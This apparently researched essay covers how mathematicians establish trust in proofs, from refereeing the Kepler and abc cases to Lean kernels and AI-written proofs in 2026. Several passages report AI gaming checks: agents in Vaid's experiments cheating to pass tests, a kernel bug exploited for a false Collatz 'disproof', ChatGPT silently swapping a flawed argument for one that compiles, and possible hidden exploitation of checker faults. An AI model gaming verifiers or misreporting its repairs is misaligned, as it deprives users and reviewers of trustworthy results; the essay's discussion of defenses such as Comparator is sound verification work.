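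The Kepler conjecture, from 1611, says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson, that consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. Hales had wondered whether he could cite Almgren's enormous proof, and his own raised the same difficulty. The *Annals* appointed twelve referees under Gábor Fejes Tóth, who ran seminars on the manuscript for several years.

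In 2003 the referees reported that they were 99% certain Hales's proof was correct, but could not certify all the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that they would never be able to, because they had run out of energy. The journal published the proof in 2005 anyway. The 99% was the referees' own estimate, and nobody could test it against a record of similar cases, but it was still much more informative than the usual favourable report.

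Hales decided that the referees' 99% certainty was not enough and organised a formal proof, which his team finished in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that it took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. During this work, he and his colleagues published a list of mistakes in the original proof, none of which overturned the theorem. The referees had been right to believe the theorem, and right that they had not confirmed every detail.

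### Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture

In all these cases the experts eventually agreed. The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor that satisfy a + b = c. It compares c with the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, and their product, 6, is smaller than 9. The conjecture is that c is rarely much larger than the product. More exactly, for any power greater than 1, c is larger than the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

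In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture using a new theory he called inter-universal Teichmüller theory. According to Scientific American's *Math Mystery*, even the experts closest to his field could not follow the papers. Mathematicians around him in Kyoto explained the theory in surveys and workshops, but many outsiders still could not tell which steps they needed to check.

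In March 2018 Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal that August, and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They concluded that the third paper has a serious flaw between its Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, where the argument derives the inequality used to prove the conjecture. Mochizuki replied that they had treated several objects as identical when his theory needs to keep them distinct. Most number theorists outside Mochizuki's circle accepted the criticism.

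Mochizuki's papers nevertheless passed peer review. *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* accepted them in 2020 and published them in 2021. Mochizuki's own institute runs the journal, and he was its chief editor, though the journal said he took no part in handling the papers. Publication changed few minds. The blog post *ABC is Still a Conjecture* described the remaining support as "a small circle of die-hards" in Kyoto and Nottingham. In 2023 the businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper that showed a basic flaw in the theory.

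Project LANA (2026), the most careful attempt to settle the matter, began as a plan to write the disputed step in Lean. Its five core members include Hoshi and several experts in formal proof from outside Mochizuki's circle. They narrowed the dispute to whether two ways of calculating a certain volume give comparable results. Mochizuki's argument depends on this, but the members could not reconstruct a proof of it. They consider their objection close to that of Scholze and Stix, but different in several respects.

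In July 2026 ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) reported that the project was still suspending judgement on whether the proof was correct, because its members' difficulty with it might come from their own understanding. Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, maintains that the logic is simple. He describes a vicious cycle in which other mathematicians won't study the papers until they are confident that the theory is correct, and can't understand the logic properly until they have studied them. His group has written Lean code for the disputed step, but he calls it skeletal, and LANA's members found that it still left much unproved.

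The vicious cycle explains only part of the dispute, since Scholze, Stix and LANA's members did study the argument. Mathematicians can usually settle such disagreements by adding detail until one side sees its mistake. In 2011 Edward Nelson claimed that the ordinary axioms of arithmetic contradict each other. Klowden and Tao (2026) recall in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that other mathematicians pointed out a subtle flaw, and Nelson accepted it and withdrew the claim. But an author doesn't have to agree, and a journal's acceptance of the paper can't replace that agreement.

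On 7 December 2026 Alpöge announced that he and a colleague, working with Claude, had proved the abc conjecture and several related results. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that he had released only the formal statements, with a placeholder for each proof, and said the proofs would follow soon. The proofs would settle whether the conjecture is true, but not whether Mochizuki proved it in 2012.

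### How often published proofs are wrong

Nobody knows what share of published proofs contain a serious mistake, partly because unnoticed errors can't be counted. Klowden and Tao write that major and minor mistakes are common in the literature, and that authors formally correct some of them while others are neglected or known only to specialists. A count of published corrections would miss the uncorrected mistakes and would mix trivial slips with false theorems.

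A better estimate would need two teams to check the same random sample of papers without consulting each other. Suppose, hypothetically, that one team finds 20 faulty papers among 200, the other finds 15, and 10 papers are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 20, so it probably found about half of all the faulty papers, which makes the total about 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain undetected. If both teams tend to overlook the same errors, as Voevodsky's readers apparently did, the true number is higher.

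The share of faulty proofs also differs from the share of false theorems. If 10% of published proofs had a serious gap but nine in ten of those theorems were true anyway, only 1% of all the theorems would be false. The share of false theorems matters more to someone who only wants to use a result. Bloch, Voevodsky, Wiles, Appel and Haken, and Hales all made mistakes that they or others could repair. This is partly because mathematicians rarely try to prove something until examples and analogies have persuaded them that it is true. Klowden and Tao add that a local error in a proof with a clear strategy can usually be fixed, because the strategy shows what the replacement step has to achieve. Users also often need less than the full theorem, which is why Voevodsky's weaker lemma was enough.

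These results are famous, though, and many able people wanted to save them. A mistake in an obscure paper may never get that attention, although it will do little harm if nobody uses the paper. Some errors can't be repaired because the theorem is false. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* lists the famous algebraists Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner among those whose claimed proofs of the Jacobian conjecture contained subtle errors. In 2026, the conjecture turned out to be false.

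Errors have occasionally damaged a whole field. In the first half of the twentieth century, Italian algebraic geometers relied so heavily on intuition that outsiders could no longer tell which of their theorems had sound proofs. Some were false, and Oscar Zariski, André Weil and others had to rebuild the foundations of the subject. Kevin Buzzard thinks it possible, though unlikely, that many accepted results today are false, according to Varsity's *In mathematics, what counts as a proof?*

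The good record of repairing mistaken proofs may not carry over to proofs by AI systems. Klowden and Tao warn that an AI system can make an elementary mistake, such as treating all odd numbers as prime, that makes an otherwise polished argument impossible to repair. The mistakes that OSVerify found in OpenAI's preprints did less damage.

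## What a computer-checked proof establishes and what it leaves to trust

Hales's referees stopped at 99% certainty because they couldn't check every calculation. A proof assistant can check them all, and in 2026 AI systems began writing formal proofs fast enough to make this practical for new research. Mathematicians use the term *autoformalization* for AI translation of written proofs into formal ones. Hales lists some milestones. In March 2026 the company Math Inc. announced a formal proof about the densest packing of spheres in 24 dimensions, about a week after announcing the eight-dimensional case. The 24-dimensional proof has about 500,000 lines of code, as many as the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. By May a group at Meta had formalized large parts of 26 textbooks. Anthropic's Fermat proof followed in September, and a few days later OpenAI published a formal proof that solutions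 of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" when an outside force acts on the fluid.

Some authors now wait for a computer to check a proof before they announce the result. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who works on the same equations, made three results public in September but held back a fourth because its Lean verification was unfinished.

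### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013, originally to prove that computer code was correct. A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. A definition fixes the meaning of a word such as "prime", and a statement uses defined words to make a claim.

Lean treats each statement as a *type*, meaning a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To check a proof, a program called the *kernel* works out the object's type and compares it with the statement.

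People seldom write these objects by hand. They use *tactics*, which are programs that search for the next few steps. A tactic may take an absurd route or contain a bug, but *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains that neither can produce a false theorem, because the kernel checks the finished object against the original statement. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

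Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three axioms, which Lean accepts without proof: the axiom of choice from set theory, a rule that two statements are equal if each implies the other, and a technical rule for treating related objects as equal.

Most mathematicians learned set theory, not type theory, and may wonder whether Lean's logic is as safe. Hales explains that both grew out of Russell's paradox of 1901, about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. Set theory forbids such a set, and type theory makes it a grammatical error to describe one. In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to translate each system into the other, if set theory is extended with inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that the usual axioms can't prove they exist.

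Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* that a claim about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Fermat's Last Theorem is such a claim, so a Lean proof of it should satisfy anyone who accepts that version of set theory. Few mathematicians expect the theory to contain a contradiction, though nobody can rule one out using only its own axioms.

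### Does the formal statement match the intended one?

Kevin Buzzard's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, November 2026) proposes four questions to ask before believing a theorem because Lean has checked it. The questions matter most when an AI system wrote the code.

Buzzard begins with how the statement of a theorem can be wrong. Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean like this: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, and it looks right. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It should have required a, b and c to be greater than 0.

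This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement and the author would soon look for the reason. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. DeDeo and Duede describe an early attempt to formalize quadratic reciprocity, a law about pairs of prime numbers, in the proof assistant Isabelle. The definition of "prime" was wrong, and no number met it. The computer accepted the proof, but the proof showed only that the law holds for every member of an empty collection.

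Testing the definition would have exposed this mistake, since nobody could have proved from it that 7 is prime. One leader of the sphere-packing project told DeDeo and Duede that such tests usually catch mistakes but are "certainly not foolproof".

How hard a theorem's statement is to check depends little on the length of its proof. Anthropic's Fermat proof is very long, but its statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. Other theorems use many more concepts. Mathlib, the human-reviewed library, contains over 100,000 definitions according to Hales, but still lacks some that current research needs. Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures received a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relied on over 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib.

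The classification of finite simple groups is harder still to read. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of it that uses a library called Tau Ceti. According to Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, people decide what Tau Ceti should contain, while AI systems write the code and run its review. The file with the statement draws on over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti. About 5,600 of them contain the definitions that matter, including most of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that belong to no regular family. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

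Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. But this argument doesn't protect against a definition that covers too much. If one entry accidentally described every finite group, the theorem would be trivially true. So somebody still needs to read the 5,600 lines, which would take a specialist a few weeks at most and is far easier than reading the original proof.

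Sometimes the formal statement isn't the paper's main theorem. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard suspects that it published before all the formal proofs were finished. But a reader who saw that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that its main theorem had been checked.

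Small projects make the same mistake. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website used Buzzard's questions to check 26 Lean files of its own. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

### Does the code compile?

Compiling a Lean project means running all its tactics, building the proof objects and passing them to the kernel. Until someone has done this, the code may look like a proof, but it hasn't been checked.

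Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His machine soon ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

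Few mathematicians own such a machine, so most have to trust someone who does. Proofs of ordinary size don't have this problem. One kernel can recheck all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, not counting the time needed to run the tactics and build the proof objects. Some projects are now much larger. In October 2026 de Moura put a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem at more than 50 million lines and mentioned proposals for libraries of over a billion. He wrote that the current way of rechecking proofs with outside kernels doesn't scale to such sizes.

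### Does the code prove that statement?

Code can compile without proving the theorem it appears to prove. Lean has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`, which authors use openly while they work, as Alpöge did with the abc conjecture. An author can also add an axiom. In the crudest case, the new axiom is the theorem itself, and the proof just cites it. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so a placeholder or an added axiom is easy to find if someone looks.

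Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. Vaid's experiments support this caution, because the agents often cheated to pass a test after seeing a teammate do so, and a formal proof must also pass a test.

The Lean manual says that for an honest proof, it is enough to see the check marks Lean displays beside the theorem. For a possibly malicious proof, it recommends a program called Comparator. A person first writes a short "challenge" file containing only the statement. The AI system then supplies a separate "solution" file, which Comparator runs in a sandbox. According to Comparator's page on Reservoir, a solution that passes proves the same statement as the challenge, uses only permitted axioms, and is accepted by the Lean kernel.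 These guarantees hold only if the sandbox works and the kernel is correct.

Comparator saves a reader from searching millions of lines for a trick, but someone must still read the challenge file. A contributor to a Lean discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive therefore wanted challenge files for claimed proofs to import nothing outside Mathlib, so that a reader would have only a few new lines to check. That works for Fermat's Last Theorem, but not yet for the classification of finite simple groups, because Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups.

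### Does the proof exploit a fault in the kernel?

The other checks provide little assurance if the kernel accepts false proofs, and in July 2026 it accepted one about the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found an exception.

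On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with the help of AI. It contained no placeholders, and Lean accepted it. It also passed nanoda, the main independent checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False, the statement that stands for a contradiction in Lean. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could have "proved" anything. De Moura's team had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

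De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that two unrelated faults were involved. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but an older version had a gap elsewhere and accepted what Lean's kernel had missed. Nanoda's developers had closed that gap a week before the Lean fault came to light, and Kumar's file passed only the outdated version.

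Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's fault. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as Lean's kernel because its author had copied the design of that part from the kernel, so it couldn't serve as an independent check there.

Nanoda was independent, but two separate programs were still not enough. The arithmetic for referees with separate blind spots only holds for accidental mistakes, and an accidental mistake that gets past one program will hardly ever get past the other. But someone looking for a false proof can choose one that gets past both. As AI systems get better at finding faults in software, each additional kernel protects less against a deliberate search than against an accident.

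The fault posed little danger to ordinary work, since an earlier stage of Lean catches the error unless the author deliberately bypasses that stage, but Comparator did not protect against it, according to Lean's release notes (2026). A few days earlier, Patrick Hulin had found a different fault with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparator's users were safe from that one, according to Lean's notes (2026) for the earlier release.

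Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean unless asked to. He helps develop Lean and follows such reports closely, so this is reasonable evidence that the problem has been rare. It is weaker evidence about the future, because later agents will probably be better at finding faults and at hiding that they have used one.

### More kernels, and a proof about one of them

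By October Lean came with four additional kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. One command rechecks a project with all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that con-leche is the first kernel written in Lean that has a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from set theory. Since a contradiction can't hold in any model, con-leche can never accept a proof of False, provided that the set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz case.

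Lean's official kernel checked that proof, which seems circular because faults in this kernel were the reason for writing con-leche. But a fault would matter only if this particular proof relied on it, and other kernels can recheck the proof. The remaining circularity is a much smaller problem than the one it replaces, because one proof about one program now supports the checking of every other proof.

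Con-leche could still go wrong if the software that translates it into instructions for the processor had a bug. To deal with this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A false proof would now have to get past two different sets of supporting software. De Moura expected lean4lean's correctness proof to be finished within a few months. According to *Lean4Lean*, work on that proof had already exposed one fault in Lean, and de Moura thinks finishing it would also have exposed the fault behind the Collatz case.

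When Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, mathematicians turned to one of these tools, con-leche, to check it.

### Whether the kernel does too much

Lawrence Paulson of Cambridge, who created Isabelle, thinks the Collatz case shows a weakness in Lean's design (Paulson 2026, in the blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?*). The fault was in Lean's built-in support for a complicated kind of definition. Isabelle's kernel contains only a little basic logic, and Isabelle's developers constructed such definitions from it, which Paulson describes as slow and tedious work. A mistake in the construction can't lead to a contradiction, because the kernel still checks every step.

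Paulson also objects to storing proof objects. Lean keeps the whole proof so that other programs can recheck it. Since the 1970s, some proof assistants have instead treated theorems as a protected kind of data that only the kernel can create, so the kernel carries out each step once and doesn't need to keep a record. Paulson compares stored proofs to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that doesn't start when you need it. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and nanoda had missed this one too.

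De Moura's post on the Collatz case appeared two days later and answers several of Paulson's points, though it doesn't mention him. The false proof needed two faults in two programs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. OpenAI's Daniel Selsam then helped to search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The search found several more mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them. De Moura also argues that storing proofs lets the kernel check them separately from the code that produced them, which might be hostile.

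Paulson is probably right that a smaller kernel would have had fewer faults, and de Moura seems to accept part of this, since Lean's developers are now simplifying its kernel. Paulson admits that people have found faults in Isabelle too, and recommends HOL Light and HOL4 to anyone who cares most about soundness. But de Moura's case for stored proofs grew stronger in the months after the exchange. Con-leche was written after most of Mathlib, and it could still check the whole library because the proofs had been stored. Stored proofs still take up memory, though, which may matter more as projects reach tens of millions of lines.

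### Whether the written proof is right

AI companies often publish a formal proof together with a paper for human readers. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that this doesn't mean Lean has checked the paper.

Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof based on the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 the original expression equals 1, but this product equals −1. They asked for a Lean version of this argument that compiles. ChatGPT returned a proof with the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted it. The formal proof is correct, but the written proof is still wrong.

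This happens because Lean checks the proof against the statement, not against the paper. An AI system that must produce code that compiles will repair or replace a bad argument if that is the easiest way to succeed. In a second example, the written proof was correct, but ChatGPT wrote a different one in Lean.

The same thing happened in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns an equation solved by reversing a derivative. It bounds the size of the solution's first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of the function the equation starts from. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 derivatives, so it proves less.

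The difference comes from how the two proofs add up an infinite series. Both split the function into waves of different frequencies. With four extra derivatives, the size of a wave with frequency r shrinks like 1/r⁴, and reversing the derivative weakens this to 1/r³. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequency near r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. By this argument, the paper's four derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses a cruder method that needs a fifth.

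Another estimate, equation 10.19, differs more. The formal version contains a quantity that doesn't appear in the paper's version, and its proof takes a different route. Bastounis and colleagues found the two hard to compare. They claim that the Lean code can't be used to confirm OpenAI's written proof, not that the written proof is wrong.

Someone who needs only the main theorem can ignore the mismatch, because five derivatives were evidently enough for Lean to accept the final result. But anyone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in a different problem is relying on the paper alone. Many readers will be doing this, because mathematicians often read proofs for methods they can borrow.

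Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case. Their result is about methods that must work for every possible text, so it doesn't show that people or AI systems can't translate a particular paper faithfully.

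It can be hard to tell whether a computer-checked proof matches the written one. DeDeo and Duede compare the two for the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result in combinatorics. The written proof has 17 labelled theorems and lemmas, while the formal one has at least 910 separate statements, so even a careful reader would struggle to match them up.

Earlier projects avoided some of this because people translated the proofs and followed the written arguments. According to Lean's slides (2026), Peter Scholze had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs, and Johan Commelin led a team that formalized it. The team confirmed the proof with minor corrections, and Scholze learned of them. An AI system could also report its repairs if someone asked it to list every place where the formal proof departs from the paper. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for discrepancies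 in Lemma 8.6, it found the mismatch in under four minutes.

### Whom and what a reader still trusts

A mathematician who cites a theorem because Lean has checked an AI-written proof of it, without running anything, still relies on:

- the people who read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, unless the statement is simple enough for the mathematician to read;
- whoever compiled the code, and their care in using current versions and comparing the result with the right statement;
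- the sandbox that kept the AI-written code from interfering with the check;
- the people and AI systems that wrote the kernels, as well as the compilers, operating system and processor that ran them;
- the consistency of set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals;
- the paper's author and referees, for any lemma or method taken from the written version;
- the people who search the kernels for faults, who have to report what they find instead of using it.

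## How mathematicians received the AI proofs of October and November 2026

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI and a mathematician at Anthropic published AI proofs that hardly anyone had read. Some came with Lean code that others could rerun, and some came only as papers. Mathematicians had to decide which to believe, and whether a proof that nobody understands is worth having.

### The October release

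On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 open problems to a public online repository. The company had not yet released the model that wrote them. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and claimed results on 372 of them, or about 9%. It claimed full solutions to 63% of those and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

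Mathematicians thought at least three of the results were at the level of a Fields Medal. One is a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter have a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says the real part is exactly 1/2. The model proved that it is never above 7/8. Earlier proofs had ruled out only a thin region near the edge, which narrows as the imaginary part grows. The new result implies that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most about x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, that bound is about 10¹⁴, and the Riemann hypothesis would reduce it to about 10⁸. The paper came with a Lean proof, whose formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

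Another paper concerns equations such as y² = x³ − 2. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The model's 62-page paper proves the same for fractions. It relies on two other new papers in the release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October, so anyone who cites it is relying on all three.

This kind of dependence had already caused trouble. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three papers because of one sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error broke an argument in one paper, and the other two used a construction from that paper. None of the three had Lean code. By 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics. In mid-November Buzzard still counted three withdrawals.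 *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's figure of 377 results on 20 November, five more than at the start.

Three withdrawals among 722 papers is a very low rate, but it includes only the errors that somebody found and OpenAI accepted. The number of problems the model attempted gives more reason for caution. If it wrote a convincing wrong proof for 1% of the problems it failed to solve, and nobody caught any of them, about 37 of the 372 results would be wrong. The 1% is invented, but a reader could not do this calculation from the 372 results alone.

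Lean removes most of this doubt for the results it covers. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later Buzzard wrote on Xena that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code didn't state the main theorem (see the previous section). He had no reason to think the others would fail his four questions, but for many of them nobody had worked through the questions yet. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

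### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a paper

Six weeks later Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. He said they had also proved the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, where each number is four more than the last. Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code has no comments and contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. A prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge thought it would be wrong to publish something so unreadable. He also wrote that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument.

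*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the proof into three steps. The first shows that certain combinations of sums over the primes up to x never rise much above √x, for ranges of x as far out as one likes. The second shows that a zero with a real part above 1/2 would violate this bound somewhere in those ranges, so there is no such zero. The third uses an old symmetry of the zeta function, under which any zero on one side of 1/2 has a mirror image on the other, so there are no zeros with a real part below 1/2 either.

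Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. Alpöge started from a method Sergei Stepanov had used to prove a simpler version of the hypothesis, in a setting where a polynomial can vanish many times at one point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this, so Claude suggested imitating it by linking about √x copies of a standard construction, called a theta lift, into a chain.

Checking began within hours. Andrew Sutherland of MIT and then Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon compiled the code, and by late evening on 20 November (UTC) two independent kernels had accepted it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo describes another check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), in which the university's servers compiled every file and replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel. The independent kernel nanoda also checked all 1,484,729 definitions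 and theorems that the main results depend on, and found no errors. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint certification of the formal statement and the proof. By then, according to Fukui, dozens of people had rebuilt the proof on their own machines.

The certification came before all the checks had finished. Maier reports that on 22 November some kernel runs were still going and Buzzard was waiting for the Comparator run to finish. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude released a much shorter proof of the same theorems, with about 76,000 lines of code, which was easier to test. Comparator confirmed the statements the next day, and all six kernels accepted the proof after a five-hour run.

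Alpöge could not have worded the statement in his favour, because Mathlib's contributors had written it long before. Fukui recounts that they nearly got it wrong. The zeta function has no value at the point 1, but Lean requires one, and an early version of the statement depended on that value, which nobody had deliberately chosen. If it had been 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that it was about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point.

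Readers who distrust the formal definition of the zeta function can instead read a statement that requires only an understanding of logarithms. Guy Robin showed in 1984 that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than e^γ · n · ln(ln n), where γ is a constant of about 0.577. The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. Sutherland connected Alpöge's theorem to this inequality through an existing formal proof, and Comparator accepted the combination.

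Not everyone was persuaded by this. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) describes a supposed debunking of the proof and the many people who spread it. Number 10's *Dueling Proofs and the Pace of Real Peer Review* (2026), a blog post critical of the AI proof, mentions the complaint that some of the proof's intermediate definitions are empty. An empty definition can make a lemma prove less than its name suggests, but it can't make the kernel accept a false theorem, because the kernel still has to check the proof of the final statement, which uses Mathlib's definitions.

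Mathematicians still had to understand the proof after it was certified. On 22 November nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. Rubinstein had begun a guide with the help of three AI systems, and its second version was 265 pages long. The guide reduces the hard first step to thirteen hypotheses in the language of ordinary number theory, but doesn't prove them. Three days after the certification, three mathematicians proposed an open collaboration to write a proof that people can read.

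### Masullo's manuscript

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted another proposed proof of the same hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had worked on it for twelve years without AI, and the draft was 940 pages. Vakil wrote in *Hurried Announcement* (2026) that Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been reading it closely for months and that it was "so far looking good". Vakil's confidence rested on "great faith in Brian's judgement". The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing, and to announce the proof only after enough people had read it.

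About eight hours later Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models. Vakil also wrote that Masullo would have to resolve all of them to mathematicians' satisfaction, and did not guarantee that the strategy was right. *12年手寫940頁 人類版黎曼證明遭挑錯* (羅, 2026), a news report from Taiwan, gives these details and adds that the mathematical physicist John Baez found only a placeholder for chapter 13, where the conclusion should have been. Masullo agreed that the manuscript was nowhere near ready to submit and that its last chapters contained many errors.

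The AI models took hours to find problems that could have taken human readers much longer, but this doesn't show that they are better readers than Conrad. He had already given Masullo extensive comments, which Masullo was still working through, so Conrad may have known about some of the same problems. Masullo's admission does suggest that some of the models' objections were valid.

According to Number 10, Conrad said that the manuscript was "undergoing major revision" and that Masullo and Vakil had faced "two unpalatable options": publish an unfinished paper or watch an AI company claim the credit first. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Frank Calegari, who blogs about number theory as Persiflage (2026), did not object to Masullo posting the draft. He objected that Vakil's post implicitly gave it the backing of the society's president and set up a false battle in the press between people and machines.

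The complaint fits the experiments on famous names, in which the names made a difference when readers were still in doubt. Nobody could have worked through 940 pages by that evening, so nearly everyone had to judge the draft by the people behind it. Accepting the two proofs required very different kinds of trust.

| | Alpöge and Claude | Masullo |
|---|---|---|
| What people received | A four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean | A 940-page draft in prose |
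| What they had to rely on | Mathlib's definitions, the kernels and the people who ran them | Masullo's care, Conrad's reading and Vakil's account of it |
| How a doubter could test it | Rerun the check on a powerful computer | Read it, or ask AI models to look for errors |
| Position in late November | Certified, about 150 times shorter, and not yet understood | Unfinished and under revision |

Comparing the two proofs is not a fair test of human against AI mathematics, because Alpöge's was complete and Masullo's was a draft that came out a year early. The comparison does show how quickly each kind of claim can be settled. A reader could use AI models to learn within hours that something was wrong with Masullo's draft, but a clean report from the same models would not have established that the proof was right. Lean could establish that Alpöge's proof was right without anyone following the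 argument.

Baez thinks Masullo's route is worth understanding even if it fails, because it differs from Claude's. He noticed that some AI agents working on gaps in Masullo's argument switched to the Alpöge–Claude proof halfway through. As with the ChatGPT proofs that Bastounis and colleagues examined, a formal proof could then compile without showing whether Masullo's own argument works.

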